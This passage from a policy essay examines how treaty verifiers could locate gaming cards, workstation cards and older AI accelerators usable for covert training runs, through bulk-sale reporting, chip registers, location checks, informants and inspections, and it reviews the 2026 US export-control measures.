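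Rahman left out graphics memory so that studios that render film and animation would not have to register. A compromise would be to count graphics memory only on cards with more than, say, 40 gigabytes. That would cover the RTX PRO 5500 but not the RTX 5090, which has 32. Some studios would then have to declare their workstations, but that is a small burden for a business that owns 16 cards costing over $11,000 each.

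### Reporting bulk sales

For new gaming and workstation cards, a verifier could track sales rather than the cards themselves. Makers, distributors and large retailers would report any customer who bought more than a set number of high-end cards within a year. Someone who buys one card for a gaming PC would not be reported. A small number of companies would do the reporting, and they already keep invoices. IAPS points out that a handful of American firms dominate the market.

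The reporting threshold has to be low enough that splitting purchases among buyers to stay under it is inconvenient. With a threshold of 1,000 cards a year, ten buyers could collect the 9,000 RTX 5090s that the 10^25 run might need without triggering a report. With a threshold of 100, it would take 91 buyers. Weimob's planned purchase of 5,000 workstation cards would trigger a report under either threshold, as would the much larger orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

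The obvious way to evade such a rule is to split an order among front companies. Banks have dealt with the same tactic for decades. American law requires them to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime to break up a payment to avoid the report. Rahman notes that investigators can detect such splitting, and suggests similar audits of organisations suspected of hiding purchases of computing hardware. To catch split orders of cards, sellers would have to add up purchases by companies that share an owner, delivery address or source of funds.

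The comparison with banking is weaker when the buyer is a state. A government can create front companies with real offices and honest-looking accounts, and it may control the investigators too. Sales reports from foreign makers such as Nvidia would still help, because they would go to an authority outside that government's control.

Bulk-sale reports also don't cover the roughly 240 million cards that manufacturers have shipped since the start of 2021. They can cover some of those cards later if second-hand dealers and rental companies also have to report large sales. A pool of old cards bought one at a time would still go unreported, but collecting thousands of cards that way takes a lot of time and people.

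### Registering older accelerators

Rahman supports a register that records who holds each chip and every transfer and retirement. Owners of older accelerators would have to declare them by a deadline. After that, a chip could leave the register only through a recorded sale or certified destruction. The burden would fall mainly on data centres, universities and recyclers, most of which already keep some kind of asset list.

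Even small numbers of old chips are worth this trouble. Developers can mix different types of hardware in one training run, and Rahman warns that adding unregistered older chips to a run on registered hardware could push it over a limit without the regulator knowing.

Chips that owners may have scrapped before the treaty are harder to deal with. One partial solution is to buy old chips back. Buying every V100 ever sold would cost about $53 million in total at the bulk price of March 2026, and buying every A100 would cost about $3.2 billion at the eBay price. A large programme would push prices up, and many owners still need their A100s. A state that wanted its chips for a secret run would not sell them at any price. But a buy-back would remove many chips from owners with nothing to hide, and the verifier would receive a processor to destroy for each payment.

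A register would be most useful for chips that are still fairly new, since they will make up most of the old hardware within a few years. Their owners know where most of them are today. If those chips aren't registered before they reach the second-hand market, the verifier will face the same missing records on a far larger scale.

### Checking the location of new chips

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

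distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Several servers can narrow its location down to a region, but seldom to a building, which helps a state that doesn't want to reveal its exact sites. Scher and Thiergart see the chip's secret key as the main weakness, since anyone who extracted it could reply from somewhere else.

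Rahman also describes chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, and chips that can exchange data quickly only with an approved group of others. All these methods need security features that many chips already in use lack, and this gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about retrofits. They suggest attaching a separate security processor to existing chips, and in 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. But someone would have to install the processor, so a retrofit works only for chips the verifier has already found.

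A verifier has to worry about whether old chips have enough computing power for a training run, even if they soon make up a small share of the total. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, chips sold over the next two years will make up 85% of it, but that growth won't reduce the old chips' computing power.

Location checks on gaming cards would be unpopular because they would amount to tracking millions of private homes. Workstation cards are a better target, since businesses buy most of them. Commercial deliveries of the RTX PRO 5500 begin only in 2027, so an early rule could cover most cards of that model if their security hardware supports location checks.

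Scher and Thiergart also describe a physical check for hardware that the verifier has located. Inspectors would limit the data moving in and out of each group of chips, leaving enough to answer users' requests but too little to share the corrections that training produces. This would suit the workstation cards that Chinese companies say they want for running finished models, but inspectors would need access to the site.

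### Building limits into the cards

Nvidia has already tried to limit one non-gaming use of its gaming cards, cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021, during a shortage caused partly by miners, it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit. The company introduced a stronger limiter that May and extended it to more models. By August, independent mining software could run the limited cards at about 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed.

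A limiter for AI training would probably be harder to design than one for Ethereum mining. Ethereum mining was a single algorithm with a distinctive pattern of memory use, whereas training is mostly matrix multiplication. Gaming cards do the same kind of arithmetic to sharpen images in games and run AI models for their owners, so a limiter might slow lawful uses. One workaround could also spread to every card of the same model.

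Limits in the hardware itself have lasted longer, because they don't depend on recognising what the user is doing. Nvidia's recent gaming cards run at half speed when they add in 32-bit precision, and they have no fast direct links to other cards. Someone can still build a pool by buying twice as many cards to make up for the slow arithmetic, but a larger pool is easier to notice from its purchases and electricity use.

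IAPS recommends that makers look for ways to separate consumer cards more clearly from data-centre chips, and that they void warranties and refuse support when they suspect someone in a country of concern is using gaming cards in a data centre. Companies that sell both kinds of chip have a commercial reason to agree, because a gaming card that trains large models well would compete with a far more expensive product. IAPS warned that this incentive could reverse if consumer cards became the only way to sell into the Chinese AI market. Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 fits that warning, although it is a workstation card rather than a gaming card. Nvidia has lost most of the Chinese AI market and now offers buyers there this card, which has more memory than a standard H100.

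### Informants, purchase records and inspections

Informants can reveal hardware that chip-based monitoring and satellite imagery would miss. Rahman rates rewards for informants as highly effective against companies and other private groups, with a very low burden on everyone else. The rewards also work immediately because they require no new hardware.

Spreading a pool across many sites makes informants more useful. Suppose that each person who works on a secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A hall with a staff of 20 would be reported 18% of the time. If the run used 249 small sites with one technician at each, the figure would be 92%. In practice, people's decisions to report are not independent, and a state can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. Rahman rates informants as weak against states because one country's informant programme cannot easily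 reach insiders who work for another government abroad.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of the chip export rules. Rahman wants a parallel programme for unauthorised training. This would matter especially for gaming cards, because buying and using them in America breaks no export rule.

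Inspections depend heavily on good leads. If s hidden sites are among N possible buildings, and inspectors visit n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − s ÷ N)^n

Rahman cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, at a rate of 18 a year, as a precedent. If the 249 sites were among a million small commercial buildings, 18 random visits would have less than a 0.5% chance of finding one. If tips and purchase records cut the list to 1,000 buildings that still included all the sites, the chance would be over 99%. One discovery could lead inspectors to the others through invoices, network records or interviews. Rahman advises coordinating visits across the suspected network, because a training run can continue after losing one site.

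This combination is the most plausible way to find scattered gaming cards. However, people could abuse it by submitting false tips to send inspectors into a rival's business or a private home. A treaty could require at least two kinds of evidence, such as a tip and an unexplained purchase, before an inspection.

Rahman recommends against capping ordinary internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic. A cap could hinder a private group but would impose an extreme burden on everyone else. Monitoring would achieve very little, because most traffic is encrypted and a training pool doesn't have to send an unusual amount.

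### The dispute over American rules

IAPS wanted BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre chips and other chips for now and eventually replace it with a technical definition. Meanwhile, BIS would monitor where consumer cards go and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads. It would also refuse the licence exception to blacklisted companies and their close partners, and allow it only for sellers that check their customers. IAPS considered BIS understaffed, so it asked Congress to approve the agency's request for $223 million in fiscal year 2025, up from $191 million.

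The purchases of 2026 strengthen the case for closing the gap now. IAPS wrote before Chinese companies ordered millions of cards and began testing whether they could train models on them, but it did recommend refusing the exception for any future consumer card highly suitable for large AI workloads. The same test could well cover the RTX PRO 5500 if BIS applied it to workstation cards. BIS could therefore stop sales under the exception without abolishing the distinction.

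According to the headline of Stan's report, Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs for the rush of orders. The company has an obvious interest in looser rules. Jensen Huang has said, according to BNN Bloomberg, that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. But a verifier might prefer that China buy licensed H200s, because the licence conditions require more information about who will use them. An export official trying to slow China's AI development would have reason to object, because the H200 is much better for training.

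A treaty also avoids the main difficulty that IAPS saw in a technical definition. Companies have a strong reason to design chips that fall just outside a definition if it decides whether they can sell them, but much less reason if it only adds the buyer's name to a register. A treaty could list the RTX PRO 5500 by name and let a technical body add similar cards every few months.

By December 2026, the US government had acted mainly on accelerators. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for chips bound for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and it makes sellers and data centres check who owns their customers. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American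 companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this requirement. None of the four main changes the rule announces concerns the exception for gaming and workstation cards.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar praised the rule for closing loopholes. BIS is accepting public comments for 60 days, until mid-January 2027, so critics of the card exception can raise it.

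Congress was preparing to go further. In July, lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing consensus on limiting chip exports (CNA, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach them to the bill, but they were not yet law.

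Two of the three measures could affect untracked hardware. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of "Blackwell-calibre" chips to China for at least 18 months. Whether the ban covers the RTX PRO 5500 depends on the final definition of that term. The card belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but it has at most about a fifth of the 16-bit speed of the B200, the generation's data-centre chip. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. It would not help find chips that left America years ago or cards that never leave the country. The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict chipmaking equipment.

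Faisal reports that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Extending that requirement to rental companies with many workstation cards would cover firms like Weimob.

### Matching methods to hardware

The best method for each class of hardware depends mostly on who holds it and whether it has been sold yet.

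| Hardware | Method most likely to find it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New accelerators | Tracking from the factory, with location checks | Smuggled chips and stolen keys |
| Older accelerators still with their first owners | Registration, backed by inspections | False claims that chips were scrapped earlier |
| Older accelerators already resold | Dealers' records and buy-backs | Owners who want to keep the chips hidden |
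| Small clusters of accelerators | A low cluster threshold with a memory limit, backed by informants | Owners who don't declare them |
| New workstation cards | Bulk-sale reports from makers and distributors | Later resale or rental |
| Gaming cards in one large hall | Power use and heat | Halls below about 10 megawatts |
| Gaming cards at many small sites | Bulk-sale reports and informants, followed by inspections | States that buy slowly and control their staff |
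| Gaming cards in private homes | Watching for public recruitment of card owners | Rental networks that conceal what the cards are doing |
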